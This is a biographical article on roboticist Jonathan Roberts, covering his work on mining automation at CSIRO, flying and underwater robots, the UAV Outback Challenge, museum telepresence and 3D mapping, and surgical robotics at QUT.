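# Jonathan Roberts: a career in robotics from CSIRO to Queensland University of Technology

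## Education and mining robots at CSIRO, 1991–2003

Jonathan Roberts is Professor in Robotics at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), a public university in Brisbane, Australia. Before that he spent nearly two decades at Australia's national research agency, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), where he rose to lead the Autonomous Systems Laboratory. Much of his work is in field robotics, which develops robots for places that haven't been arranged to suit them, such as mines, farms, reefs and the open air. A robot in a mine has to cope with dust, mud, diesel fumes, violent vibration and rock that moves with every blast, whereas a factory robot usually handles parts that arrive in a known position under steady light.

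### A doctorate in computer vision

Roberts earned an honours degree in aerospace systems engineering at the University of Southampton, in England, in 1991. He stayed for a doctorate in computer vision and parallel computing, which he completed in 1994, according to his QUT staff profile, *Professor Jonathan Roberts*. His interest in aerospace came from the Star Wars films, which he told CSIRO had made him want to be an astronaut or a space scientist.

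Roberts's doctoral work was about cars. In *Attentive Visual Tracking*, Roberts and Charnley (1993) tried to make a computer follow other moving objects in real time, using a camera on a moving vehicle. Most tracking methods of the day assumed that only the camera moved. Roberts and Charnley dropped that assumption because other things on a road move too. They tracked corners, small image points where brightness changes in two directions, because a corner's motion is unambiguous, while a point on a straight edge can slide along the edge without any visible change.

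Each corner got its own small program, a tracker. The tracker guessed the corner's next position by assuming that it would move as far as it had moved last time. If r(t) is the position in the image at frame t, the guess is

r(t + 1) = 2r(t) − r(t − 1).

The tracker then searched a small window around that spot and picked the candidate whose brightness and gradients best matched the old corner. It needed no three-dimensional model of motion. On outdoor scenes with about 500 corners, the windows covered roughly a fifth of the image, which cut the computation by a factor of five.

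This saving meant that a new object could appear where no tracker was searching, so Roberts and Charnley added two kinds of search region. They placed a frame around the point from which the scene seems to expand as a car drives forward, and a strip near each side of the image, where an overtaking car first comes into view. They ran the method on recorded footage of a village street, at about 20 km/h, and of a motorway, where the side strip picked up an overtaking vehicle. These were demonstrations, and they gave no count of lost or false tracks.

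The trackers were independent, so they could run in parallel on many processors. In a companion paper, *Parallel Visual Tracking*, Roberts and Charnley (1993) reported reaching half the normal video rate on 30 transputers, processors that could be linked into networks. Roberts and Charnley named collision avoidance as the next task. Roberts continued to work on that problem after moving to Australia, though he soon had to do so without cameras.

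### Draglines and explosives

Roberts joined CSIRO in 1995 to work on mining machines, starting with draglines. A dragline is an excavator that strips overburden, the rock and soil on top of a coal seam. It drags a bucket towards itself on ropes, hoists it, swings its whole upper body and boom around, and dumps the load to one side. The boom is typically 100 m long, and the bucket carries more than 100 tons about once a minute. CSIRO engineers Peter Corke and Graeme Winstanley described one such machine with Roberts in *Modeling and control of a 3500 tonne mining robot* (1998). The project had begun in 1993, two years before Roberts joined, according to *Dragline Automation* (Winstanley, Usher and colleagues, 2007).

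The bucket is hard to control because it hangs from its ropes like a pendulum. No motor acts directly on its sideways swing, so the operator has to damp it by adjusting how the machine turns. A full bucket at full reach has about half the inertia of the rest of the machine. Moving the bucket through the air takes about 80% of a one-minute cycle. The team set out to automate that part and left the digging to the operator.

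The team first used a camera to measure the swing that the computer had to damp. By the end of 1995 this worked on a scale model with a 10 m boom, but only with an artificial target on the ropes. From 1996 they tried it on a production dragline at Meandu mine near Brisbane, where the software had to pick out a bucket full of rock against a background of rock, at any distance from 5 to 100 m, by day and night, in rain and dust. The camera system was not good enough for this, so the team switched to two laser scanners, which measured the position of the hoist ropes instead of the bucket. By the end of 1997 the machine was building small piles of spoil. The team then had to remove its equipment, for what Winstanley and colleagues call external reasons.

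The work started again in 2001 on an older machine at the Boundary Hill mine in central Queensland. The operator filled the bucket and pressed a button, and the computer hoisted, swung, dumped and returned the bucket through waypoints the operator had marked beforehand. Small motors moved the operator's own levers, so the operator could override the computer at any moment by taking hold of them. In a two-week trial in 2002, the system completed 3,042 of 12,235 cycles and moved about 250,000 tons, about 82 tons a cycle.

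Winstanley and colleagues judged the swing control to be as skilled as an operator with six months' training, though they called this assessment subjective. It matched or beat the human operators in some cycles but was on average three to seven seconds slower per cycle. This was mainly because it had no map of the terrain, so the operators set cautious way-points and the bucket rose higher than it needed to. The remedy was a laser at the tip of the boom that mapped the terrain. Roberts and Winstanley are the inventors on a patent application for terrain mapping with satellite positioning and a laser. With the swing control and mapping combined, a scale model dug and dumped 50 loads in a row in late 2005. In other experiments, an operator in Boston directed the model in Brisbane through a web browser. According to CSIRO's *Dragline Automation*, the mapping reached the market through a licence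 to LC Engineering. In 2007 the developers of the swing control still described it as precommercial.

Roberts's underground work also included 30-tonne haul trucks and vehicles that load explosives. To blast rock, miners drill holes into the roof or floor of a tunnel and pump in a liquid explosive, which means standing close to the rock face. In 2001 the explosives maker Orica paid CSIRO for a prototype that found the holes in a simulated rock wall and pushed a charging tube into them by itself. *The Application of Wireless LANS in Mine Automation* (Einicke, Duff and colleagues, 2002) describes the prototype as a source of parts for a later commercial project, with control from the surface. Roberts was one of the paper's eight authors.

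### Why a loader should drive itself

The best-known of these machines is the load-haul-dump vehicle (LHD), a low, articulated loader that scoops up broken ore, carries it along a tunnel and dumps it into a crusher or a truck. The ore comes from a stope, the cavity left by blasting. Stresses in the rock make rockfalls likely there, so people are not allowed to enter. For much of the time, ore flows out of the stope to a spot where a driver can collect it safely, but at a certain stage the loader has to go in.

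Mines already had two ways to operate a loader without a driver on board. Under line-of-sight remote control, the driver stops short of the stope, climbs down, steers the loader in with a handset and climbs back on when it returns. Doing this for every load takes time, and the driver risks an accident with each climb. Other mines had moved the operator to a video screen for the whole cycle. That was safer but often slower than having a driver in the cab, because, as Einicke and colleagues explain, a remote operator perceives too little of the tunnel to drive fast. An automatic system promised to be as safe as video control and as fast as a driver in the cab, and perhaps to let one operator run several loaders.

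CSIRO and the University of Sydney began in 1996 by fitting an LHD with sensors at Mount Isa, in north-west Queensland, to find out which ones worked underground. Scheding, Nebot and colleagues, including Roberts, Corke and Jock Cunningham, compared the results in *Experiments in Autonomous Underground Guidance* (1997). Laser scanners did very well. A full project followed in July 1998, funded by six mining companies and two equipment makers. It aimed to automate the driving and dumping, but not the digging, with a kit that could be fitted to existing remote-controlled vehicles and needed little extra equipment in the tunnels (*Automation of Underground LHD and Truck Haulage*, 1998).

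### How the loader finds its way

In their patent *System for relative vehicle navigation* (Google Patents), Elliot Duff, Roberts, Corke and Cunningham compare the two halves of their method to a rally driver and navigator. The driver keeps the car on the road while the navigator reads pace notes and calls out the turns. Neither needs the car's exact coordinates.

The driver's half is reactive navigation, in which the loader steers by the tunnel walls its sensors detect at that moment, without a path fixed in advance. A laser scanner at each end sweeps a half-circle 25 times a second, in steps of half a degree, out to 50 m. At 30 km/h the loader covers about a third of a metre between sweeps. The software works out the free space ahead from each sweep.

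It then fits a path into that space with a "snake", a flexible line through a chain of points. Imagine rails across the tunnel ahead like the rungs of a ladder, one per metre out to about 15 m. Each rail carries one point of the snake, which can slide left or right but not forwards or back. The tail stays fixed to the loader. The computer shifts the points until it finds the line with the lowest total "energy", a score with three parts:

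E = E(walls) + E(bending) + E(hints).

The first part of the score grows as the line comes near a wall, and the second grows as the line curves more sharply. The third lets the navigator's half push the line to one side. The snake is longer for a faster loader and stiffer for one with a wide turning circle. The result is a smooth path well clear of the walls, and its curvature gives the steering angle. A high minimum score means that even the best path curves sharply or runs close to rock, so the loader slows down, and it stops if the score stays high.

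That is enough to drive along a tunnel, but not to choose between two tunnels. The navigator's half holds a rough map of nodes, which are mostly intersections, and the branches between them. For each branch, the map stores a length and driving hints, such as a top speed, a gradient or an instruction to keep to the left wall where the tunnel has an odd shape. The loader's position is only the name of its branch and the distance to the next node, which the computer estimates from wheel turns and other on-board measurements of motion.

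These estimates drift because tyres slip and wear. The system corrects the drift only when the loader reaches an intersection, a method called opportunistic localisation. To recognise an intersection, the software reduces the free space in the scan to a skeleton of lines, removes the insignificant stubs, and compares the remaining forks with the next node expected from the map. It ignores any forks that don't match that node.

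The patent's example is a trip from node A to node G through B, E and F. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four branches is 200 m long, the distance count is 3% too high, and the route turns left at B.

1. The loader leaves A and follows the walls. By the time it really reaches B, the count stands at 206 m. The 6 m error has had no effect on the steering, which depends only on the walls.
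2. Near B the software checks the scans for the expected junction. A side tunnel on the left would show up as laser returns from beyond the line of the left wall.
3. Once it has matched the junction, the navigator's half sends the hint "turn left". The software confines the far points of the snake to the left-hand stretch of their rails, and the path bends into the side tunnel.
4. The count goes back to zero for the branch from B to E, and the same steps repeat at E and F.

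The resets keep the error within 6 m, whereas without them it would reach 24 m by the time the loader arrived at G. The system needs no beacons in the tunnel.

The inventors contrast this with absolute navigation, the older approach. In that approach, the computer works out the vehicle's coordinates, often with the help of reflective beacons at surveyed positions, compares them with a stored path and steers to reduce the difference. They call such a vehicle "effectively blind" because a wrong position can send it into a wall that its own sensors could have detected. The inventors had a competing system to sell, and a designer could add wall sensors to an absolute system as a safeguard. However, a control loop that depends on the position estimate is still affected by errors in that estimate. The patent also states that the relative method needs walls and cannot cross open ground.

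### From a cloth tunnel to a Caterpillar product

Before going underground, the team built an artificial mine at its Brisbane site. The walls were made of cloth, which stopped the laser beams but let radio signals through, so that one wireless access point could reach the loader anywhere. In 1999 the 30-tonne loader drove there at full speed with no operator input. *Autonomous Control of Underground Mining Vehicles using Reactive Navigation* (2000), by Roberts, Duff, Corke, Pavan Sikka, Winstanley and Cunningham, presented the system to robotics researchers. *Automation of an Underground Mining Vehicle Using Reactive Navigation and Opportunistic Localization*, a 2002 CSIRO paper, reports full-speed runs at the test site and then at an operational underground mine.

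Caterpillar, the American maker of heavy machinery, took an exclusive licence to the patented system and sold it as MINEGEM. This came about through a 2001 joint venture between the firm Lateral Dynamics and Caterpillar Elphinstone. CSIRO's *Load Haul Dump (LHD) Automation* gives the launch date variously as 29 April 2003, 2004 and 2009. The first release must have come before 2009, because the team put the loader forward for the 2008 IEEE/IFR Innovation and Entrepreneurship Award, whose nominees must describe a commercial product and its success, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *IEEE/IFR Innovation and Entrepreneurship Award (IERA)*. The exact day in April 2003 seems to record a real event, and general sales may have followed in 2004, but this is a guess.

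CSIRO lists the prize submission among the project's documents but does not claim a win, so the evidence shows only that the project was entered. *Research/Industry News* (2008) reported that more than one winner shared the award that year.

CSIRO cites mines that reported 40 to 60% more productivity with the system than with manual operation, and less wear on the machines. It does not name the mines, explain how they measured productivity, or define manual operation. The definition matters because a loader under line-of-sight remote control loses time on every load, so it is easier to improve on than one with a driver in the cab. The figures also come through CSIRO, which developed and licensed the system. Productivity probably did rise, but the size of the gain is less certain.

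In *Opportunistic Localization and Reactive Navigation in Confined Environments*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Gorskiy and Grönbäck (2023) took up the two ideas again for driverless vehicles in underground mines.

### What "fail-safe" can mean

A 30-tonne loader that drives itself must also be able to stop for obstacles. Roberts and his two dragline colleagues discussed this problem in *Issues in Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mining and Construction Vehicles* (Roberts, Winstanley and Corke, 1999). The paper begins with a misunderstanding about the term "fail-safe", which mine owners use when they ask for obstacle detection and which has two dictionary meanings. Engineers usually mean a system with a feature that counteracts an anticipated kind of failure, while customers are likely to mean a system that cannot fail. An engineer can therefore deliver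 the first kind of system in good faith to a customer who believes it is the second.

Their main argument is that direct obstacle detection alone can never be fail-safe in a changing place such as a mine. Most systems for cars used this method. They sent out a radar or laser beam, treated an echo as an obstacle, and treated any direction without an echo as clear. But an echo can also be missing because the sensor failed to detect something, for instance an object that absorbed the beam or reflected it away, and the vehicle cannot tell this from a clear road. Radio tags on people and vehicles have the same flaw, since the system cannot distinguish a tag with a dead battery from no tag.

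The alternative is to search for free ground, F, which the sensor has positively measured as drivable. Obstacles are now whatever lies outside both F and N, and N becomes a third category, unknown ground, which the vehicle must not enter. If the scanner breaks or dust blocks the beam, F shrinks, and the vehicle has a reason to stop. In the other design, the same failure looks like an open road.

This method is more demanding because the sensor has to sit high enough to view the ground, and the computer must track the vehicle's pitch, roll and travel to join one scan to the next. For the LHD, the team planned to use a laser scanner at each end, inertial sensors, Doppler radar and a wheel-based distance count, and required the system to be able to stop the loader from 30 km/h.

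Roberts and colleagues wrote that it was impossible to make direct detection fail-safe, but that it may be possible with the free-ground method. They were right to be cautious about the free-ground method, because the loader would still drive into a hole that the scanner wrongly measured as solid ground.

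## Flying robots and the leadership of CSIRO's robotics laboratory, 2003–2014

While Caterpillar was bringing the loader to market, Roberts was already working on robots that fly and swim. His QUT staff profile features six of his papers, all from 2003 to 2011, and none mentions mining in its title. Over the same years he moved from building machines to running CSIRO's robotics laboratory.

### Cheap sensors in the air and on the reef

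A small helicopter tips over or drifts away within seconds if nothing controls it, so its autopilot needs continuous measurements of its tilt, height and speed. *System Design for a Small Autonomous Helicopter*, by Roberts, Sikka and Overs, described an experimental helicopter that carried all its automation hardware and needed no radio link to the ground.

Research groups of the time often bought inertial and satellite-positioning units that cost far more than the helicopter. Roberts, Corke and their colleague Buskey tried to do without them. Their 2003 flight controller relied on a low-cost inertial sensor and a pair of small cameras. The inertial sensor measures turning and acceleration, from which the computer estimates the tilt. The cameras supply height and speed. A patch of ground appears at slightly different places in the two images, and this shift shrinks as the helicopter climbs:

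h = f b / d,

where h is the height, b the distance between the cameras, f their focal length in pixels and d the shift in pixels. Take invented values of 500 pixels for f and 0.3 m for b. The shift is then 15 pixels at a height of 10 m, but only 5 pixels at 30 m. An error of one pixel changes the estimate by less than a metre at 10 m and by at least 5 m at 30 m, so the method suits low flight. With the height in hand, the computer can also convert the movement of the ground between images into a speed, once it has subtracted the effect of the helicopter's own rotation. Roberts had followed points through images from a moving vehicle for his doctorate, so this was familiar work.

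In the same year, Roberts and Corke compared their helicopter with one from the University of Southern California, whose sensors cost about ten times as much as the vehicle. The helicopters differed mainly in how accurate their sensors were and how often they gave readings.

In a 2005 project, Roberts worked with Stefan Hrabar and others on using cameras to guide aircraft along city streets. They combined stereo vision with optic flow, the apparent motion of the surroundings across an image. A near wall appears to move faster than a distant one, so an aircraft can keep to the middle of a street by steering away from the faster side. Like the underground loader, the aircraft can use the walls to steer without knowing its coordinates.

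Coral reefs were harder still, since satellite positioning does not work under water. Most underwater vehicles needed a tether or a lot of equipment installed around them. *A new robot for environmental monitoring on the Great Barrier Reef* (Dunbabin, Roberts and colleagues, 2004) presented a cheap vehicle that could navigate without either. The team, led by Matthew Dunbabin, later called it Starbug. *A Hybrid AUV Design for Shallow Water Reef Navigation* (Dunbabin, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) described this autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) further. It was a "hybrid" because it compromised between two shapes. A slim, torpedo-like vehicle travels far on one battery but turns badly, while a boxy one with many thrusters can hover beside a coral head but drains its battery quickly. Starbug used cameras as its main sensor and took a satellite fix only at the surface. Dunbabin hoped that scientists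 would deploy such vehicles in large numbers, which is realistic only if each one is cheap.

### The aerospace automation centre

Roberts, Corke and Rod Walker, a professor at QUT, came up with the idea for the Australian Research Centre for Aerospace Automation. The centre held a workshop under that name in 2005, on the future of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). CSIRO and QUT signed a five-year joint venture agreement for it in 2008, and the Queensland Government helped pay for the building. Roberts was its deputy research director from 2008 until the venture ended in 2013, so he had worked closely with QUT for years before he moved there.

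One of the centre's larger projects, Smart Skies, dealt with how aircraft with and without pilots could share airspace. The researchers developed software to keep aircraft apart automatically, on-board systems to detect and avoid collisions, and a mobile system for tracking aircraft. Roberts co-wrote a 2011 article about the project with six others.

### The search for Outback Joe

Roberts also helped invent the UAV Challenge, a flying contest. According to *Australia has some very Smart Skies* (Symonds, 2010), the idea came up in a Sydney taxi in 2005. The UAV Challenge organisers credit the idea to Walker, Roberts and George Curran, who was also at CSIRO. Armed forces already used UAVs routinely, and the founders wanted to bring them into civilian life. They set up one event for high schools and another that was open to anyone in the world and had a task that seemed impossible.

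The open task was to find Outback Joe, a mannequin dressed as a lost bushwalker, in the country around Kingaroy airport in south-east Queensland. Under the rules published by UAV Challenge, a team had 60 minutes to search an area at least 3.7 km square, up to 9 km from the airport. It had to report Joe's coordinates to the judges, and could drop him a half-litre bottle of water only if the coordinates were accurate to within 100 m. The aircraft then had to return. If it strayed outside the search area or the lane leading to it, the team had to terminate the flight. To qualify, teams submitted two technical reports, a video and a record of at least five hours of autonomous flight.

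A rough calculation, with invented figures for the aircraft, illustrates the difficulty. An aircraft that searches for 40 minutes at 90 km/h flies 60 km. To see all of a 13.7 km² square in that distance, it has to photograph a strip about 230 m wide. If the image is 1,280 pixels across, each pixel covers 18 cm of ground, and a man lying down is about ten pixels long.

For years, though, most teams never got far enough for the search to matter.

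| Year | Furthest progress | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Some autonomous flight at the airport | No team passed the flight checks |
| 2008 | Two teams passed the checks | One aircraft crashed on take-off, and the other team aborted soon after |
| 2009 | One aircraft just inside the search area | Its engine stopped; wind flipped another aircraft on the way there |
| 2010 | A team located Joe to within 15 m | It released the bottle too early |
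| 2012 | An on-board computer found Joe by itself | The bottle had already fallen off |
| 2014 | Four teams completed the task | |

The 2009 aircraft made an emergency landing less than 100 m from Joe, but its team did not know he was there. In 2010 the University of North Dakota's team found him. Roberts, the head judge, called 2010 "the best year so far" in CSIRO's *Flying robots on the up and up* (2010).

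The search-and-rescue format ran from 2007 to 2014, according to UAV Challenge. Some accounts wrongly date it to 2011, but the rulebook for the 2010 event was already titled *Search and Rescue Challenge Rules* (2010). In 2011 the organisers extended the contest to 18 months and began holding the open event every second year, so there were six of these events in eight years. CSIRO's *UAV Challenge* places the search for the lost bushwalker in 2016, but the organisers had replaced it with another task by then.

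Roberts explained the 2012 result in an interview for CSIRO's podcast, *UAV finds (and nearly saves) Outback Joe* (Gartner, 2012). About 70 teams had entered, and four took off. A Canadian team searched about 65% of the area with a camera that did not work, and two other aircraft crashed. The fourth belonged to CanberraUAV, a group of hobbyists and open-source programmers, who knew from the rules roughly what Joe would be wearing. Because blue is rare in nature, their software looked for blue patches. It used the aircraft's height to calculate how large a pair of jeans should appear, and discarded patches of the wrong size. It then checked for a yellow or orange patch next to the blue one, which would be the shirt. After 35 to 40 minutes, small pictures of Joe appeared on the screen at the ground station, but the bottle had come loose about ten minutes into the flight.

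Two teams finally completed the task on 25 September 2014 (*Outback Challenge 2014*, sUAS News, 2014), and four had done so by the end of the event. CanberraUAV won the A$50,000 prize on points after dropping its bottle 2.6 m from Joe. The other three bottles landed between 24 and 68 m away. Roberts, who had moved to QUT by then, told Australian Aviation that he and his colleagues knew of nobody else who had succeeded with affordable UAVs in such a sophisticated search and rescue (*Canberra team wins UAV challenge*, 2014).

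The search was easier than a real one. The teams knew what Joe was wearing, he did not move, and 14 km² is a small area by outback standards. Most of the fourteen teams that flew still failed, but amateurs with cheap aircraft had done something no team had managed in the five earlier events. In *How the Outback challenge was won*, Roberts, Frousheger and colleagues (2016) count more than 350 teams and 2,000 people over the six events. Walker, who had died in 2011, is a co-author.

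In the 2012 interview, Roberts had already described the next step, in which an aircraft would choose its own landing place on a remote farm, wait for the farmer to load a blood sample, and fly back. He hoped to see this in five or six years. The organisers set a version of this task in 2016. CanberraUAV's main aircraft brought a sample back, but the mission did not count as complete because a second aircraft, which relayed the first one's signals, crashed. The contest stopped after 2019 because of the pandemic, and the organisers later ended it for good.

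The interviewer also asked whether photographers would use drones to spy on celebrities. Roberts replied that any new technology can be used for good or bad and that this one "has to be controlled". He pointed to existing rules from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, but thought people also needed to develop a culture of using drones properly. He expected drones to get smaller, partly because phone makers had turned accelerometers and gyroscopes into cheap, mass-produced parts. His helicopter team had needed low-cost inertial sensors of this kind ten years earlier.

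### Running the laboratory

At CSIRO, Roberts became a Science Leader in robotics and then Research Director of the Autonomous Systems Laboratory. QUT gives no start date for either post, but he was research director by early 2013 at the latest, and probably in 2012. Computerworld Australia used that title for him when CSIRO had been developing its museum robot for almost a year. The Register (2012) reported on that work in May 2012, and the first school tours took place in March 2013. In September 2013 CSIRO's press office called him a research program leader, while the news site Robohub still used the older title. This was probably the same job after a reorganisation.

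He led more than 45 scientists and engineers. Robohub's *Outdoor autonomous systems with Jonathan Roberts* (2013), a podcast interview from July of that year, covered a good sample of their work:

- Starbug, by then a tool for surveys of marine life;
- a robot helicopter for inspecting power lines, buildings and bridges;
- a six-legged robot for mapping ground too rough for wheels;
- a "stealth" robot for watching animals in their habitat.

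The laboratory also built large outdoor networks of wireless sensors, and its customers came from farming, mining, manufacturing and energy. The interview also touched on manufacturing, which became one of Roberts's main subjects after he moved to QUT a year later.

In September 2013 Robohub asked several laboratory heads whom they hired. In his answer, *Jonathan Roberts on “What do you look for when hiring a roboticist?”* (2013), Roberts looked first for people passionate about seeing their results "be used by industry or the public". He also wanted a strong publication record and a keenness to try robots in new domains and demonstrate them in the field. He expected senior staff to have experience in winning funds and turning technology into applications. He treated practical use as part of the job rather than as a goal he had to argue for. This fits his own record, since the loader had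 reached mines through a commercial licence and amateurs had used UAVs through the contest.

Roberts was also president of the Australian Robotics and Automation Association in 2007 and 2008, and general chair of the Field and Service Robotics conference in 2013, according to QUT. In 2013 he was video editor of *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* and sat on the editorial board of the *Journal of Field Robotics*.

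### A museum visit by robot

Two projects from the end of his time at CSIRO were meant for the public. The first put telepresence robots in the National Museum of Australia in Canberra. These mobile robots have a camera and a link that let a distant person look around and talk. CSIRO credits the idea to Roberts. The partners were the museum, the federal communications department and AARNet, which runs the data network for Australian universities and research.

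The museum had two of the robots, each with a wheeled base, a touch screen, several computers and a "head" with a panoramic camera. A robot followed a museum educator through the gallery, stopping at positions the team had chosen beforehand for a good view. The class needed only a web browser, a broadband connection, a webcam and a microphone. According to CSIRO, pupils could ask the educator questions, and the educator could set them multiple-choice questions and watch the answers come in.

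The robot's camera recorded in all directions at once and sent everything to a server, and each pupil chose which part to view. Unlike in an ordinary video call, where everyone gets the same picture, one child could look at the exhibit while another looked at the ceiling, and neither had to turn the robot. Roberts told The Register that the project would also help people understand what Australia's new National Broadband Network was good for. This second purpose helps to explain why the government paid for the project.

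Tes' *Coming to a classroom near you* (2013) reported the first tours by two schools in March 2013. That November, three schools in different states saw the remains of Phar Lap, Australia's most famous racehorse, together for the first time. His heart is in Canberra, his hide in Melbourne and his skeleton in New Zealand, according to CSIRO's *Robot rings in Phar Lap trifecta* (2013). QUT says the project won the 2013 Australia and New Zealand Internet Award for Innovation. In October 2014, Smith's *National Museum robots offer virtual field trips to remote school students* (2014) reported that the robots were reaching dozens of classrooms.

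Geek in Sydney's *Danger Will Robinson! National Museum robot is a really poor idea* criticised the project, pointing out that ready-made telepresence robots cost less than $10,000 and that the government spent about as much as the project's budget on subsidies for real school trips to Canberra. The blogger would have digitised the collection, so that hundreds of schools could browse it at once without bad camera angles or people in the way. This is a strong argument if the aim is to look at objects. But children can't ask a virtual collection questions, and CSIRO put live conversation at the centre of its case. A person with a hand-held camera could also provide that conversation, and much more cheaply. The robot's remaining advantage is that it gives each pupil a separate view. The number of classrooms shows that schools took up the offer, but not that pupils learned more from it than they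 would have from a good website.

### Mapping a building on foot

CSIRO also planned to build three-dimensional models of real places for teaching, which was close to what the blogger wanted. It would use a laser mapper called Zebedee, named after a character on a spring in the children's programme *The Magic Roundabout*.

Zebedee is a laser scanner on a spring, which a person carries through a building. A simple laser scanner, like those on the loader, measures distances in a flat slice. As the person walks, the spring makes the scanner sway, so the slice sweeps over the floor, walls and ceiling without a motor.

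The hard part is that the scanner never keeps still. Each measurement is an offset q from wherever the scanner was at that instant. To place the point on a map, the software has to compute

p = x(t) + R(t) q,

where x(t) is the scanner's position at time t and R(t) is a rotation that describes which way it was facing. Neither is available from outside, because satellite positioning is unreliable indoors. The software has to estimate both from the scans. The same piece of wall turns up in many successive sweeps, and the software looks for the path through the building that makes all these copies coincide. If the path is right, the wall comes out thin and flat in the map. A wrong path makes it thick or doubled.

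In September 2013 CSIRO announced a map of the inside of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Cramped stairs and complex architecture had prevented earlier systems from mapping it, according to CSIRO's *3D mapping is a ‘Pisa’ cake for Aussie scientists* (2013). The scan took about 20 minutes. Roberts told HuffPost UK that a research team often needed days or weeks to map a heritage site as accurately and in as much detail as Zebedee could in a few hours.

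His biography at QUT goes further and calls him "the first person to 3D map the interior" of the tower, using his team's system. Reports from the time credit a group. Italy Magazine named CSIRO and scientists from the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, and Construction Management also mentioned the Italian partners. The phrase could be literally true if Roberts carried the scanner up the stairs himself, but the achievement still belongs to the team. The word "first" is better supported, although the press coverage closely follows CSIRO's own announcement and so adds little independent evidence. CSIRO also described the map as the first "comprehensive" one, so there may have been earlier partial surveys.

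Roberts and his colleagues also worked with Queensland Parks and the University of Queensland to map Fort Lytton, a nineteenth-century coastal fort in Brisbane. According to QUT, the fort became the first Australian site in CyArk, an international digital archive of cultural heritage.

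## Professor at QUT: surgery, manufacturing and collaborative robots, 2014–2024

Roberts left CSIRO in 2014 to become Professor in Robotics at QUT. His QUT biography gives the year but no reason, and he does not seem to have given one publicly. He already knew the university well from his post at the aerospace automation centre, which he held until 2013, but his research subjects changed. He had tried to get people away from the machines in mines, whereas robots in operating theatres and factories would have to work beside people.

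The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision, which studied how robots can use cameras to understand and act in the world, also started in 2014. The Australian Research Council (ARC), a government body, funded it for seven years. The centre's profile, *Jonathan Roberts*, lists him as a chief investigator with the dates 2014–2021, while QUT says he became one in 2017. Both could be right if he joined in another role and the profile shows only his last title.

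He also taught a project unit in mechatronics, which combines mechanics, electronics and software. Student teams design and build a product to meet a customer's needs. In 2015 he became a senior editor of *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*. According to the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing (ARM) Hub, where he also has a post, he was on the journal's founding editorial board and served as senior editor for five years.

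### Why keyhole knee surgery is difficult

Roberts co-founded QUT's Medical and Healthcare Robotics team soon after he arrived. World Science Festival Brisbane's *Jonathan Roberts* describes him as leading it with an orthopaedic surgeon. The surgeon was evidently Ross Crawford, who presented the group's plans with Roberts. Crawford performs about 150 hip and 150 knee replacements a year, according to Australian Cobotics Centre's *Ross Crawford*.

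In undated slides titled *Medical & Health robotics@QUT*, Roberts and Crawford distinguish three ways to use a surgical robot. The surgeon can steer it from a console, program it beforehand and supervise it, or move the tools by hand while the robot blocks cuts in the wrong place. They consider robots that cannot see to be only smart tools, not true assistants, and argue that the next improvement will probably require robotic vision, because sight is the surgeon's most important sense in most procedures.

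Their main example was knee arthroscopy, a keyhole operation in which the surgeon slides a thin camera, called an arthroscope, and instruments into the joint through small cuts. The surgeon watches a flat, narrow picture on a screen. The cavity is so tight that the camera sits almost against the tissue, which makes it hard to tell which part of the knee is in view. The tissue also has little texture to distinguish one structure from another (Ali, Jonmohamadi and colleagues, *Arthroscopic Multi-Spectral Scene Segmentation Using Deep Learning*, 2021). Roberts and Crawford were part of that team, which developed software to label the structures in each image. According to *Towards Robotic Knee Arthroscopy* (2021), surgeons often lose confidence in recognising even the meniscus, the pad of cartilage between the bones.

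The instruments are also awkward to steer, because the joint opens up enough for them only when someone moves the leg into the right position. The surgeon therefore has to keep lifting and holding the leg while handling the camera and tools.

In an anonymous survey, the group asked 93 Australian surgeons how often this leads to accidental damage. Jaiprakash, Roberts and Crawford (2017) reported the answers in *Surgeons admit to mistakes in surgery and would use robots*, an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Half said the cartilage on the ends of the bones was damaged in at least one in ten operations. A third said it was damaged in at least one in five, and seven said it happened every time. The body does not repair this cartilage, and the damage can contribute to osteoarthritis, the disease that surgeons often hope to treat. Nearly 59% found the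 operation physically challenging, and more than a fifth had felt pain themselves afterwards.

These are estimates, and a surgeon may not notice every scratch, so the true rate could be quite different. Although 86% said they would use a robot, the question was about one that reduced cartilage damage. Only 47.3% saw a future role for semi-autonomous systems in this operation, which is probably a better guide to what surgeons expected. Researchers have also questioned whether arthroscopy helps some patients at all, as Jaiprakash and her co-authors acknowledged, so a robot could make the operation safer for those patients without making it more useful.

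### Adding depth to the picture

In 2017 the team won A$996,000 from the Australia-India Strategic Research Fund to improve the surgeon's view. Crawford led the project, according to the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision's *New Class of Medical Robotics to Make Keyhole Surgery Safer*. The partners included the Indian Institutes of Technology in Madras and Kharagpur, the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi and the company Perfint Healthcare. Existing systems could track only bones and instruments. The team wanted to combine tiny stereo cameras with ultrasound to track tendons and ligaments as well, in three dimensions and in real time.

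Stereo cameras measure depth from how far a point shifts between two images, as the pair on Roberts's helicopter did. The lenses have to fit through a small cut, so they sit very close together, but the tissue is close too. For example, if the focal length were 500 pixels and the lenses were 2 mm apart, a point 20 mm away would shift by 50 pixels, and a one-pixel error would change the estimated distance by about 0.4 mm.

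That would be accurate enough for many purposes, provided the software can find the same point in both images. But smooth tissue has few distinctive points to match. Ultrasound doesn't depend on surface texture, and it can also detect what lies beneath the surface. However, Dr Fontanarosa told HealthTimes that people need lengthy training to interpret ultrasound images. That is a good reason to have software interpret them.

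### Tracking the bones inside a leg

The group also wanted a robot to hold and move the leg, which would free the surgeon's hands. Controlling such a robot requires knowing where the bones are. *Real-time Joint Motion Analysis and Instrument Tracking for Robot-Assisted Orthopaedic Surgery* (Strydom, Banach and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to measure their positions. Roberts, Crawford and Jaiprakash were among its six authors.

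Surgical tracking systems typically follow reflective balls on a frame that the surgeon pins to the bone. The camera stands on a tripod beside the patient, where staff and equipment block its view. From their observations, Strydom and colleagues estimated that keeping the view clear made operations 17% longer on average. Surgeons did not track the leg during arthroscopy.

The team refined its own system in three experiments on cadavers. Standard marker frames broke within minutes during the first arthroscopy, so the team designed new ones for the thigh bone, the shin bone and the arthroscope. It also mounted cameras above the corners and centre of the operating table, aiming to keep at least three markers in view of three cameras at all times. With this arrangement, the team did not lose track of the leg during any movement.

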